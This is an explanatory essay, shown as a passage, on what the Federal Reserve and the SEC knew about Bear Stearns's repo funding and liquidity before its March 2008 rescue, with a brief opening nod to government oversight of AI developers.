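# What the Federal Reserve did not know about investment bank funding before the Bear Stearns rescue, and what this implies for AI oversight

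## How investment banks funded themselves, and who watched them

On March 14, 2008, the Federal Reserve lent $12.9 billion to Bear Stearns, an investment bank that was running out of cash. Investment banks trade, underwrite and finance securities such as stocks and bonds. Unlike commercial banks, they take no insured deposits, so they borrow from other financial firms, and in 2008 much of that borrowing fell due every morning. The Fed did not supervise Bear Stearns and had never examined its finances. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the firm and received its liquidity figures, but had no money to lend. How much this split mattered is still in dispute. The answer matters for newer cases too. For example, if a developer of advanced AI fails and a government has to step in, the government may know as little about the company as the Fed knew about Bear Stearns.

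### Borrowing overnight against securities

Investment banks raised much of their money through repos, short for repurchase agreements. A repo is a loan in the form of a sale. The investment bank sells securities to a lender and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The difference is the interest. If the investment bank cannot buy the securities back, the lender keeps them and can sell them. Because their price may fall in the meantime, the lender hands over less cash than the securities are worth, and this gap is called the haircut. With a 5 percent haircut, an investment bank can borrow $95 against $100 of bonds.

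Small haircuts let firms borrow heavily. *The Tri-Party Repo Market before the 2010 Reforms* (Copeland, Martin and Walker, 2010), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, gives the example of a firm with $1 billion of its own money. The firm buys $1 billion of securities and, with a 5 percent haircut, borrows $950 million against them. It uses that to buy more securities, borrows $902.5 million against those, and so on. In billions of dollars, the total it can hold is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. In general, the ceiling is the firm's own money divided by the haircut, though real firms usually stayed below it.

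Suppose this firm also sells $1 billion of long-term bonds to investors and keeps the proceeds in cash. Its balance sheet then looks like this:

| What the firm owns | $ billion | Where the money came from | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | 20 | Overnight repo (secured) | 19 |
| Cash | 1 | Long-term bonds (unsecured) | 1 |
| | | Capital | 1 |
| Total | 21 | Total | 21 |

Repo is secured funding because the lender holds collateral, while the bonds are unsecured because their buyers have only the firm's promise to repay. The $1 billion of cash is the firm's liquidity pool, the money and easily sold securities it keeps available for sudden demands. If repo lenders raised the haircut on the whole portfolio from 5 to 10 percent, the firm could borrow $18 billion instead of $19 billion, and covering the $1 billion difference would use up the pool in a day.

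### Solvent and out of cash

The Federal Reserve's *What is the difference between a bank’s liquidity and its capital?* (2013) defines capital as the difference between everything a firm owns and everything it owes. Capital absorbs unexpected losses. Liquidity is how easily the firm can turn what it owns into cash to meet what falls due. Farag, Harland and Nixon explain in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a primer for the Bank of England, that capital is a source of funding and may already be tied up in assets that nobody will buy today, so the common phrase "holding capital" is misleading because it suggests money set aside.

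The firm in the table can fail in either way. If its securities lose 6 percent of their value, it loses $1.2 billion, which is more than its $1 billion of capital. It then owes more than it owns and is insolvent, even if every lender is willing to wait for repayment.

Suppose instead that the securities keep their full value, but lenders who supplied $4 billion of the repo want their money back today. The firm is solvent, with $21 billion of assets against $20 billion of debts, but it has only $1 billion in cash. The lenders return the collateral, worth about $4.2 billion. The firm could probably sell it for that much over a few weeks, but the best offer today may be 75 cents on the dollar. At that price, the firm has to sell $4 billion of securities to raise the missing $3 billion, and the $1 billion loss wipes out its capital.

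So a shortage of cash can make a firm insolvent within a day. An official who inspected the firm's books that morning would have called it solvent, correctly at that morning's prices. Doubts about a firm's capital can also cause a shortage of cash, as Farag and colleagues note, because they give lenders a reason to stop lending.

### The daily unwind

The large investment banks did most of their repo borrowing in the tri-party market, where a third firm, the clearing bank, stood between borrower and lender. It held the collateral, valued it, applied the haircut and moved cash and securities between accounts on its own books. The United States had two such banks in 2008. JPMorgan Chase cleared for Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch, and Bank of New York Mellon cleared for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The lenders were mainly money market funds, which invest spare cash for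 short periods, and firms that lend out securities and need to invest the cash they receive in exchange. The market peaked at $2.8 trillion in April 2008, and the largest borrowers each financed more than $400 billion.

Copeland and colleagues describe how the day ran before later reforms. The investment bank and its lender usually agreed on an amount, an interest rate and a term before 10 a.m. The haircut was already set in an appendix to a standing contract, so they did not bargain over it. The investment bank then traded all day. It did not know which securities it still owned and needed to finance until the securities transfer systems had closed, the last of them at 4:30 p.m. It then assigned those securities to the loans agreed that morning, and at about 5 p.m. the clearing bank moved the securities to the lenders and the cash to the investment bank.

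Between 8 and 8:30 the next morning, the clearing bank returned the cash to the lenders and the securities to the investment bank. This "unwind" covered every loan, including those with weeks left to run, which the clearing bank "rewound" in the evening. The investment bank needed its securities during the day to trade them, and returning everything was simpler than swapping individual bonds in and out of thousands of lenders' accounts. The clearing banks also often did not know which loans were due to end, because nobody was required to tell them.

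But someone has to finance $19 billion of securities between 8:30 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, and once the lenders had their cash back only the clearing bank was left. It became the daytime lender, for the whole amount, to every investment bank it served. In slides on the market, the New York Fed described this credit as "neither capped nor committed": it had no upper limit, and the clearing bank had not promised to give it. The contract let the clearing bank refuse to unwind. Some lenders did not realise this, though a refusal would almost certainly have forced the investment bank into default, since it could not do business without its securities. Jamie Dimon, who ran JPMorgan, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), in the chapter *March to August 2008*, that he had not been fully aware of the risk in his own bank's clearing business until the Bear Stearns crisis.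 (The clearing banks cut this daytime credit back in the years up to 2015.)

The unwind also changed a nervous lender's incentives. Copeland and colleagues show this with a simple game in which an investment bank has three lenders and survives the night if at least two of them lend again. A lender's payoff is S if it renews and the bank survives, O if it gets out with its cash, and F if it is caught in a default. S is better than O, and O is better than F.

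The first case is a market with no unwind, in which a lender who wants to leave gets the cash only if the firm survives. Leaving is then never the better choice, so all three lenders renew. If two lenders leave, the firm fails and the third gets F whether it renews or leaves. If at least one of the other two stays, the third gets S by renewing and at most O by leaving.

With the unwind, a lender who leaves has the cash by 8:30 and gets O whatever happens next. Renewing is still better if at least one other lender stays, but if both others leave, renewing brings F. There are now two outcomes, everyone renewing and everyone leaving, in which no lender has reason to change course. The firm's assets are the same in both, and the outcome depends on what each lender guesses the others will do. The real market had more than 4,000 lenders, but the ten largest supplied about 60 percent of the cash,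 so the guesses of a few large lenders could decide the outcome. Removing the unwind also has a drawback, because lenders who know they may be stuck could be slower to lend.

Repo lenders had reasons to run even when they held good collateral. Steven Meier of State Street, a repo lender, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that lenders did not want the unpleasant business of selling off collateral. Prices could also fall before the sale was done. Money market funds were often not allowed to own the long-term securities they had accepted as collateral, so they would have had to sell them at once if the borrower defaulted. Copeland and colleagues point out that a fund named in the news alongside a failing borrower could face withdrawals by its own investors. Many lenders therefore looked at the borrower first and the collateral second. Investment banks, however, had been moving from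 unsecured borrowing into repo because they believed it was more stable.

Rising haircuts apparently did not give early warning of trouble in the tri-party market. Copeland and colleagues found that haircuts there barely moved between July 2008 and early 2010, a period that includes the failure of Lehman Brothers; lenders kept their terms until they withdrew altogether. Haircuts did rise elsewhere, and Fed analysts noted that they doubled for some mortgage securities. The researchers, who worked at the New York Fed, had no data for September 2007 to July 2008, so their finding does not cover the weeks around the Bear Stearns run. If the tri-party market behaved in March 2008 as it did that September, anyone watching its haircuts would have had very little notice.

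### Lending of last resort

When a solvent firm runs out of cash and can no longer borrow elsewhere, the usual remedy is a loan from the central bank, acting as lender of last resort. The rule for such lending goes back to the English journalist Walter Bagehot in 1873. *Ten Years After Bear*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, quotes a modern version by Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, which says that central banks should lend early and without limit to sound firms, against good collateral and at a rate above the normal one.

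The firm in the table illustrates the purpose of each condition. If a central bank lends it $3 billion overnight against the $4.2 billion of securities that the departing lenders gave back, the firm avoids the sale at 75 cents. It survives, and if it later fails, the collateral protects the public. But if the firm had already lost $1.5 billion on its mortgages, the same loan would pay out the lenders who ran first and leave the loss with those who stayed, which is why the borrower should be sound. Collateral reduces how much a central bank needs to know about the borrower, but somebody still has to value the securities, and a central bank that has never seen the portfolio may have only one night to do it.

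The other difficulty is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. An investment bank that expects a rescue has less reason to keep a large liquidity pool, and lenders who expect one have less reason to care whom they lend to. After the Bear Stearns rescue, some investors concluded that the government had set a precedent. That August, Patrick Parkinson, a senior Fed economist, was weighing ways to prevent a fire sale of repo collateral, and told colleagues that the options carried "lots of risk to Fed/taxpayer, lots of moral hazard."

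The United States had long dealt with moral hazard at commercial banks by requiring them to accept close supervision in return for being able to borrow from the Fed. Investment banks had neither access to Fed loans nor close supervision, which made sense as long as the Fed really would let one fail.

Before 2008, the Fed had never had to find out how investment banks funded themselves. When the stock market crashed in 1987, the president of the New York Fed pressed large commercial banks to lend to securities firms. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, his successor brought its creditors together and got them to pay for the workout. Both times, the Fed relied on private firms to get money where it was needed. But banks were becoming a smaller part of the system. Money and Banking cites an estimate that their share of American financial intermediation fell from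 70 percent in 1985 to 34 percent in 2007.

The Fed could lend more widely under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in July 1932. It allowed loans to any "individual, partnership, or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances." At least five members of the Federal Reserve Board had to agree, the borrower had to post satisfactory collateral, and the Fed needed evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit elsewhere. *The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* (Sastry, 2018) concludes from the legislative record that Congress had ordinary businesses in mind, at a time when many towns had no bank left. According to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, the Fed made 123 such loans between 1932 and 1936, worth $1.5 million in all. It activated the clause again in 1966 and 1969 but lent nothing.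 A 1991 amendment removed wording on collateral that the Fed had read as a bar to most lending of this kind. The Cato Institute has noted that this change cleared the way for large loans to firms other than banks. By March 2008, the Fed had not made a Section 13(3) loan in more than seventy years.

### Who was responsible for what in early 2008

American regulators divided up large financial groups by the type of company at the top. The Fed supervised bank holding companies, the parent companies of commercial banks, including Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw groups built around savings institutions. The SEC was responsible for the five large investment banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. It had long regulated their broker-dealers, the units that trade for customers, and since 2004 it had supervised the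 whole groups under the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) program.

The SEC knew that the firms it supervised could not count on a central bank for funding. Erik Sirri, who ran the responsible division, told a Senate committee in October 2007 that its supervision program emphasized liquidity because such companies "do not have access to an external liquidity provider." The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC’s Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit finished six months after the rescue, noted that the Fed could provide emergency funding and the SEC could not. A staff member at one of the supervised firms told the auditors that the SEC seemed to worry only about customers' assets and the Fed only about depositors. That is one person's impression, but it fits the two agencies' mandates fairly well.

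The Fed did have some contact with the investment banks. The New York Fed traded almost daily with their securities arms, which were among its primary dealers, the firms it had chosen as trading counterparties, but it did not lend to them in emergencies. The Fed also supervised the group that included JPMorgan, Bear Stearns's daytime lender in the repo market. But no regulator was responsible for that market as a whole. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary at the time, later said that it "grew very, very quickly with no single regulator having a purview of it."

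Accounts of the failure disagree about what the Fed could have done from this position. The first question is whether it could have examined the investment banks' funding before it had to lend, either by legal right or by asking the SEC, the clearing banks or the firms. If it could have, a lack of authority does not explain much, and the puzzle is why it did not ask. The second is whether the data would have warned it. The SEC had liquidity figures, but a figure that assumes repo lenders will keep lending can look healthy until they stop. The third is whether anyone would have acted on a warning, when the choices were to make a firm shrink while it still looked sound or to promise it public money and accept the moral hazard.

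## What the SEC's supervision program measured

The liquidity figures the SEC held in March 2008 came from the CSE program, which was less than four years old. Before 2004, the SEC had limited information about the parts of each group outside the broker-dealer, where trouble could start and spread. *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), the SEC rule that created the program, gives the example of a parent company that moves capital out of its broker-dealer to support a struggling affiliate. This would not break the capital rule, but it would make the broker-dealer more likely to fail in a volatile market.

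### Why the firms volunteered

Part of the pressure came from a European Union directive that took effect in 2005 and required every financial conglomerate operating in the EU to have a supervisor for the whole group. An American firm without equivalent supervision at home faced extra capital charges in Europe, or the cost of setting up a separate European holding company. Firms told the SEC they needed a supervisor who would satisfy the Europeans.

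A broker-dealer has to subtract from its capital an allowance for losses it might suffer, and what remains must stay above a minimum. Under the standard rule, the SEC prescribed the allowance, but the program let its members calculate it with their own risk models. For market risk, the model had to estimate a ten-day loss that the firm should exceed only one time in a hundred, and the firm deducted at least three times that estimate. The SEC expected the deductions to be lower than under the standard rule, and one person who commented on the proposal objected to the models for that reason.

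To qualify, a broker-dealer needed at least $1 billion of capital before these deductions (its "tentative net capital") and at least $500 million after them. Its parent company also had to consent to SEC supervision of the whole group.

The SEC asked the parent companies to consent to supervision because it could not compel them. It had legal authority over the finances of broker-dealers, so it made group supervision a condition of an exemption that the broker-dealers wanted. Some commenters doubted that it had the authority to do even that. Congress had created another route to group supervision in 1999, which the SEC put into effect with a companion rule. That route was also voluntary, and it excluded groups that owned certain types of banks. No firm had chosen it by March 2007. At least three of the five investment banks owned savings institutions and probably could not have used it.

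The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this bargain in *Financial Market Regulation* (2007). GAO found that a firm that broke the program's rules could lose its membership, but the SEC could not bring an enforcement case against it solely for breaking them. The SEC could also impose extra conditions or make the firm use a larger multiplier in its capital calculation. SEC staff told GAO that the prospect of losing membership, and of European regulators hearing about it, was enough to make firms comply.

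To join, a firm applied for the exemption, and SEC staff reviewed how it managed its risks, including liquidity. Before the SEC's commissioners approved a firm, inspectors were supposed to check that its practices matched its application. The commissioners approved the five investment banks between December 2004 and November 2005, four of them before the inspection process was complete. Bear Stearns joined at the end of that period. Citigroup and JPMorgan, which the Fed supervised, also used the new capital method for their broker-dealers. The British regulator, the Financial Services Authority, accepted the SEC as an equivalent supervisor for all five investment banks.

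### What the firms reported

The firms sent the SEC monthly, quarterly and annual filings, including financial statements and risk reports much like those their own senior managers read. SEC staff also met the firms' risk managers and financial controllers at least once a month. The staff wrote up these meetings for each other and for the commissioners, covering matters such as changes in a firm's risk models or the effect of Hurricane Katrina. One staff member attended every firm's meeting in a given month to look for common themes. The staff also compared how the firms handled particular businesses, such as derivatives linked to hedge funds.

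| What the SEC received | How often | When the firm had to give notice |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio of the whole group | Monthly | Below 10 percent, or likely to fall below it |
| Tentative net capital of the broker-dealer | In regular filings | Below $5 billion |
| Risk exposures and an analysis of liquidity risk | In regular filings | No general threshold |
| Size of Bear Stearns's liquidity pool | Daily by early 2008 | Below $5 billion |

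The notices were meant to arrive while there was still time to act. The $5 billion threshold for tentative net capital, for example, was five times the minimum. After a notice, the SEC would consider whether the firm had to take remedial steps. The SEC Office of Inspector General knew of one case in which a firm had reached the 10 percent threshold or was likely to reach it, and judged that the staff had responded reasonably.

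The 10 percent figure came from the Fed's definition of a "well-capitalized" bank holding company. The ratio, which followed the international Basel standards for banks, is a firm's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for little and risky ones for more. The firm in the earlier table has $1 billion of capital and $21 billion of assets. If risk weighting reduces those assets to $7 billion, the firm reports a ratio of about 14 percent, well above the 10 percent threshold, even though its assets are 21 times its capital.

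Bear Stearns was in a similar position. The SEC's *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (2008) gave its ratio as 13.7 percent at the end of December 2007 and 14.4 percent a month later. The firm's total assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity, and the program set no limit on that multiple.

### The liquidity standard

Because these firms could not count on borrowing from the Fed, the SEC added a liquidity standard to the capital ratio. The parent company had to hold enough cash and other financial resources to meet its expected outflows for at least one year, under these assumptions:

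- The firm cannot borrow any new money without collateral, and it has to repay its existing unsecured debt as it falls due.
- Lenders keep lending against good collateral, though perhaps on worse terms.
- The firm does not sell assets to raise cash.
- Cash inside a regulated subsidiary, such as a broker-dealer, stays there, because in a crisis its regulator would not let the money leave.

The firms developed the detailed scenarios themselves, and SEC staff used them to judge whether a firm had enough.

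Suppose that the firm in the earlier table has $600 million of bonds falling due within the year and expects $200 million of other outflows. It needs $800 million and has $1 billion in cash, so it passes. If $300 million of that cash sits in its broker-dealer, only $700 million counts and the firm is $100 million short. In both cases, the firm also owes $19 billion in repo that falls due every morning. The standard excludes this debt from outflows on the assumption that repo lenders will renew their loans, which proved false in March 2008.

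Under the stricter part of the standard, the SEC counted only cash that the parent company could move to wherever it was needed. A large investment bank had many subsidiaries in several countries, and its consolidated accounts showed all their cash as one total, including any that was trapped in a subsidiary.

Under agreements that the SEC made with the Financial Services Authority in April 2006, each firm also had to keep a fixed minimum of cash or highly liquid securities in a liquidity pool. The minimum was $10 billion for four of the firms and $5 billion for Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five.

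### How the SEC checked Bear Stearns's pool

The SEC's *Bear Stearns Liquidity Pool Inspection* (2007) is a staff memo on an inspection to check whether that $5 billion was really there. It carries the date March 4, 2007, but the year must be a mistake for 2008, because the staff describe an accounting error from January 2008 and mention the firm's collapse. If the day and month are right, the inspection began less than a week before the run on Bear Stearns.

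Three SEC employees met the firm's treasurer, Bob Upton, and two of his colleagues, and later its business unit controller. The inspectors first reviewed what the pool contained and where it was held. Most of the money was in money market funds, which paid more than bank deposits and let the firm withdraw cash overnight. Three regulated subsidiaries held their own pools, which Bear Stearns correctly left out of the total. It also left out its credit lines, which included a $1.5 billion account at Citibank for late-day emergencies, about $3 billion of secured lines from three banks, and $6 billion to $8 billion of unsecured lines from 15 to 20 banks. The firm told the inspectors that it probably could not draw the full amount of the unsecured lines in a falling market.

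Next, the inspectors traced how the firm arrived at its daily figure. Treasury staff started at 7 a.m. with a projection of the day's payments, and by about 10 they had a reasonable idea of what they would need to settle. If they were short of cash, they looked for funding, treating the pool as a last resort. In the evening, they moved as much leftover cash as they could to the parent company. A regulated subsidiary could repay what it owed the parent but could not lend to it, so each could send only as much as the parent had lent it.

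The firm also produced a daily report on the pool and on its secured and unsecured borrowing due within a year. The controller's staff checked the report against the firm's ledger every day, but only for large discrepancies. They did a fuller reconciliation at the end of each month, and resolving the differences took another two to four days.

The inspectors concluded that the process relied heavily on manual work and was prone to error. The treasury had no written supervisory procedures, and its guidelines on how to invest the pool were still in draft after almost a year. In late January 2008, one of the firm's broker-dealers had recorded that the parent owed it $3 billion. The parent paid, and its pool fell to $4.8 billion, below the required minimum. In fact, the broker-dealer had owed the parent $3 billion. Bear Stearns notified the SEC and other regulators, and Matthew Eichner, an assistant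 director in the SEC division that ran the program, began to monitor the pool daily. (The SEC has also stated that it monitored the firm's capital and liquidity every day from mid-2007, after two hedge funds that Bear Stearns managed had collapsed. It may have received other daily figures before it began to receive this one.)

The SEC Office of Inspector General later wrote that Bear Stearns had met its $5 billion requirement continuously. The memo contradicts this, and the auditors acknowledged that they had not recalculated the firm's figures. The shortfall was brief, and according to Cox's letter the pool stood at $8.4 billion on January 31. But Bear Stearns had lost track of $3 billion in a quiet week, so a supervisor could not trust its figures without checking them.

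The inspection was mainly an accounting check of whether the cash existed, whether the parent could use it and whether the records agreed. The memo contains much less about the repo lenders. The inspectors noted that Bear Stearns tried to finance all the securities in its subsidiaries through repo, and that a trading desk could not do so until the day after it bought a security. They also noted that the treasury was keeping spare cash instead of using it to pay down secured loans, which made the pool larger without reducing the amount lenders could demand back the next morning. SEC staff did take a copy of the firm's funding report for March 8, which covered short-term secured borrowing.

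They had also asked for an internal audit of the treasury's main computer system. Bear Stearns collapsed before they received it.

### About twenty people for five firms

About 13 people did the SEC's continuous monitoring in 2008. They worked in teams of three, and in 2007 each analyst covered at least two firms. They had backgrounds in economics, accounting and finance, and relied mainly on meetings, conversations and the firms' filings. None of them had a permanent desk at a firm. By comparison, the Fed assigned each of its largest bank holding companies a team of 3 to 11 people that was in regular contact with the managers responsible for each type of risk.

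Another seven people carried out inspections, two in Washington and five in New York. A separate SEC office had inspected the firms until March 2007, when Cox moved the work into the division that monitored them, so that the same people would follow a firm's risks and test its controls. By mid-September 2008, the new group had three inspections under way and had not finished any. The SEC asked Congress for money to expand the program from about 25 people to 40, but only after Bear Stearns had failed.

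The SEC had so few people that it depended on the firms to calculate their own numbers and explain them candidly. The monitors told GAO that they did not always share their findings with the SEC's inspectors, because they relied on the firms' managers being open with them.

### What reached the Federal Reserve

GAO's report, published a year before the rescue, covered how the SEC, the Fed and the Office of Thrift Supervision worked together. It describes no arrangement for routinely sending the five investment banks' liquidity figures to the Fed.

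The SEC had agreed to give the Fed information from its examinations of broker-dealers, but only those owned by financial groups that the Fed already supervised. A pilot program let the Fed share information about a particular holding company with the SEC. The SEC had also talked regularly with supervisors at the New York Fed while setting up the CSE program. When the Fed asked to meet some of the investment banks to discuss valuation, the SEC arranged the meetings. These meetings are the most relevant to the rescue because they show that the Fed could reach the firms through the SEC when it asked, at least on a narrow technical subject. They are weak evidence about whether the SEC would have handed over daily funding data.

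Both agencies also had reasons to be careful about sharing information. The SEC investigates and punishes violations of securities law, and a Fed official told GAO that the Fed did not want banks to see it as a "fact finder" for the SEC, because banks might then share less with their own supervisors. Officials at both agencies noted that the SEC might not have the same legal protections for confidential information as bank regulators. These worries were about data going from the Fed to the SEC, so they do not explain why so little went the other way, though they probably made a general exchange harder to negotiate.

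GAO recommended more systematic collaboration, and the agencies broadly agreed. The Fed and the SEC signed a general agreement to share information in July 2008, almost four months after the Bear Stearns rescue.

### The end of the program

Cox closed the program on September 26, 2008. By then, JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies supervised by the Fed.

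American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* quotes Cox as saying that "voluntary regulation does not work." He argued that the program had been flawed from the start because firms could leave whenever they liked. SEC staff had been more confident in 2007, when they told GAO that firms had too much to lose by leaving. After Bear Stearns failed, they told the SEC's auditors that the option to leave created tension whenever the SEC wanted to impose stricter requirements. Both accounts could be true, since the SEC might have hesitated to impose those requirements even on a firm that never wanted to leave.

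The SEC kept its authority over the broker-dealers of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. It would now rely on the Fed for information about their parent companies, under the agreement the two agencies had signed in July.

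## What the Fed could see, and the last week of Bear Stearns

While the SEC ran its program, the Fed gathered its own information about Bear Stearns from a weekly form, its supervision of banks that dealt with the firm, conversations with traders and calls to the SEC. Each source covered part of the firm's funding. The Fed had to ask the SEC or Bear Stearns itself for the size of the liquidity pool.

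### The Fed's sources before March 2008

Every primary dealer, including Bear Stearns's securities arm, filed the weekly form, FR 2004, with the New York Fed. Dealers reported their holdings, trading and financing in broad classes of securities as of the close of business each Wednesday. The financing part separated overnight loans from longer ones, so New York Fed staff could have seen whether Bear Stearns was relying more on overnight money. But dealers did not have to report on the form who their lenders were, what haircuts those lenders charged or how much free cash the parent company had. Weekly reports were also too infrequent to track a run. Bear Stearns's liquidity pool was near its peak on Wednesday, March 5, and by the next reporting date, March 12, the firm was a day away from running out of cash.

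Outside Bear Stearns, the best record of its repo borrowing was at its clearing bank, JPMorgan. According to *March 2008*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on the collapse, JPMorgan had been valuing the collateral for these loans daily, which helped it move quickly when Bear Stearns came up for sale. The Fed supervised JPMorgan's parent company, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency was the main supervisor of the bank itself. Examiners at both agencies had more reason to ask whether the clearing business could hurt JPMorgan than whether one of its customers could fund itself the following week. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, later said he had not been fully aware of the risk in that business, and his examiners may not have been either.

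The Federal Open Market Committee, the Fed body that sets interest rates, held an emergency call on the evening of March 10. In the transcript, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 10, 2008* (Federal Reserve, 2008), officials mention the two clearing banks only as the firms that would transfer collateral for a new lending program, and nobody cites a figure from either bank.

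Market contacts gave the Fed its most current information. William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, had his staff survey several hedge funds and a real estate investment trust about the haircuts they faced. The transcript of the committee's next meeting, the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 18, 2008* (2008), records his report that haircuts had risen most for mortgage securities without government backing and were also rising for safer collateral. The Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee March 18, 2008 Presentation Materials* (2008) show that the highest haircut on a one-month loan against the debt of government-sponsored agencies rose from 3 percent on March 3 to 5 percent a week later.

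But hedge funds borrow from investment banks, so the survey mainly measured the terms on which dealers lent to their customers. It did not cover the terms on which money market funds lent to dealers, and a run on Bear Stearns depended on those terms.

The Fed could also read Bear Stearns's published accounts, but these made the firm look smaller than it usually was. Bear Stearns sold assets at the end of each quarter, which lowered its ratio of assets to capital, and bought them back at the start of the next. Upton, the treasurer, called this "window dressing."

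That left the SEC. Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed, told the committee on March 10 that the Fed had a "very close-running relationship" with the dealers' supervisors. In practice, the contacts that week were calls and emails about particular worries, and the Fed received figures on Bear Stearns when one of its officials asked for them. (Whether the Fed could have demanded more is a separate question.)

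### Daily reports, weekly reports and daily again

The SEC had much better figures, though not always every day. After two of Bear Stearns's hedge funds failed in the summer of 2007, Eichner and a colleague from the SEC, Michael Macchiaroli, visited the firm on a Sunday in August. They then required daily liquidity reports, and every weeknight Upton sent the SEC an update with details of the firm's repo and its commercial paper, which is short-term unsecured debt. According to *March 2008*, the reports slowed to once a week after Bear Stearns raised cash in September by selling long-term bonds. This does not fit the SEC's statement that it monitored the firm's liquidity every day from mid-2007. Daily reporting resumed after the accounting error in late January.

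Several lenders pulled back while the reports were less frequent. In October, the fund manager Federated Investors stopped buying Bear Stearns's commercial paper, though it kept lending through repo. State Street Global Advisors began making only overnight repo loans to the firm. Fidelity capped its total lending and shortened its loans. Meanwhile, Bear Stearns was replacing commercial paper with repo.

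The SEC published the size of the pool for most days between January 31 and March 13 in Cox's letter to the Basel Committee. The pool doubled from $8.4 billion on January 31 to $17 billion on February 6. The letter has no figures for February 8 to 21, but the pool was $15 billion on February 22. It peaked at $21 billion on March 5 and 6, more than four times the required minimum, a week before the firm ran out of cash. On Friday, March 7, it fell by $3 billion. Cox blamed the run on rumors, but they began late the following Monday, so they cannot explain this drop.

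The table shows what happened next, with the pool at the end of each day beside what the two agencies knew or did.

| Day | Pool ($ billion) | SEC | Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 10 | 18.1 (15.1 adjusted) | Worries that repo lenders will stop renewing | Discusses rumors about Bear Stearns and approves a lending facility |
| Tuesday, March 11 | 11.5 (15.8 adjusted) | Hears from the New York Fed that hedge funds are leaving Bear Stearns | Announces the facility |
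| Wednesday, March 12 | 12.4 | Tells the Fed that the firm's capital is "fine" | Asks the SEC about liquidity; Geithner hears from the firm's chief executive |
| Thursday, March 13 | 2.0 | Tells the Fed that the firm expects to file for bankruptcy | Sends examiners to the firm overnight |

The adjusted figures allow for the SEC's customer protection rule, which requires a broker-dealer to keep the net cash it owes customers in a special bank account and not use it for its own business. Large firms usually recalculated the amount once a week, so one payment into the account could take billions out of the pool in a day. Cox does not explain the adjustments in his letter, but they presumably remove this effect.

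The adjustments turn Tuesday's $6.6 billion fall in the pool into a $0.7 billion rise. Cox nevertheless used the unadjusted fall to show how much damage the loss of secured funding had done. The run may have drained little cash before Wednesday, a day for which the SEC published no adjusted figure. The drain is clearer on Thursday, when the pool lost $10.4 billion. An adjustment as large as Tuesday's would still leave a fall of $3.1 billion.

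### Monday: "fly blind for a little time"

The committee met by telephone at 7:15 p.m. on March 10 because lending between financial firms was drying up. Dudley described a spiral in which falling prices led dealers to demand more collateral from hedge funds and other borrowers. The borrowers then had to sell securities, which pushed prices down again. The Fed already lent to banks through the Term Auction Facility, which worked much like its ordinary loans to banks but avoided the stigma of asking for one (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Investment banks could not use it, and Dudley said the banks that could were not necessarily passing the money on to them. He proposed a new facility for primary dealers.

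Dudley said early in his presentation that Bear Stearns was rumored to be having trouble funding itself and that its shares had been down 14 percent at one point that day. He mentioned this alongside the falling shares of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, as a sign of how bad conditions had become. He gave no figure for Bear Stearns's cash or repo borrowing, and nobody asked for one.

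Several officials asked whether the Fed knew enough about the firms it was about to lend to. Dennis Lockhart of the Atlanta Fed asked whether any primary dealers were in serious condition. Dudley answered that the Fed could lend less to dealers it had less confidence in, but did not say whether there were any. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed asked whether the Fed could judge a dealer's credit the way it judged a bank's. Dudley said it would make a judgment, but without "the same level of knowledge about the institution," because it was not the main supervisor.

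Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed then asked whether the Fed could evaluate Bear Stearns and refuse to let it take part, and what a refusal would do to the firm. Dudley pointed out that the SEC was watching the financial strength of nearly all these firms, and that any refusal would stay private. Fisher was not satisfied. "We can fly blind for a little time," he said, but he wanted the Fed to gain some authority over the dealers in return, and he expected critics to accuse it of "almost lending blind."

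Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed raised the opposite danger, that the Fed might hasten a dealer's failure by shutting it out of the new facility. He asked whether the Fed had the right information to do that. Geithner agreed that the risk was real. He also doubted that the supervisors knew enough, because even they had limited ability "to understand in real time what is actually happening." He said that the Fed could not redesign the regulatory system that evening and that the alternatives to the facility were worse.

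All nine voting members approved it. Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed, who had no vote that year, objected that the Fed was trying to change the prices of particular assets without evidence that the market had failed.

Fed officials therefore knew on March 10 that they lacked information about the dealers. They relied mainly on collateral, haircuts and borrowing limits to protect the Fed, and made no specific plan to get liquidity figures before the first loans.

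The SEC had a more specific worry that day, about Bear Stearns's repo lenders. They had renewed all their loans, but SEC officials thought this would "probably not continue," according to *March 2008*. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke had spoken to Cox during the day and told the committee that Cox strongly supported the new facility. Nobody on the call mentioned the SEC's concern about Bear Stearns, and it is unclear whether anyone at the Fed had heard about it.

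### Tuesday: help that would arrive too late

On Tuesday morning, the Fed announced the Term Securities Lending Facility (TSLF). The facility would lend primary dealers up to $200 billion in Treasury securities for 28 days in exchange for other collateral, according to the New York Fed's *Statement Regarding System Open Market Account Activity* (2008).

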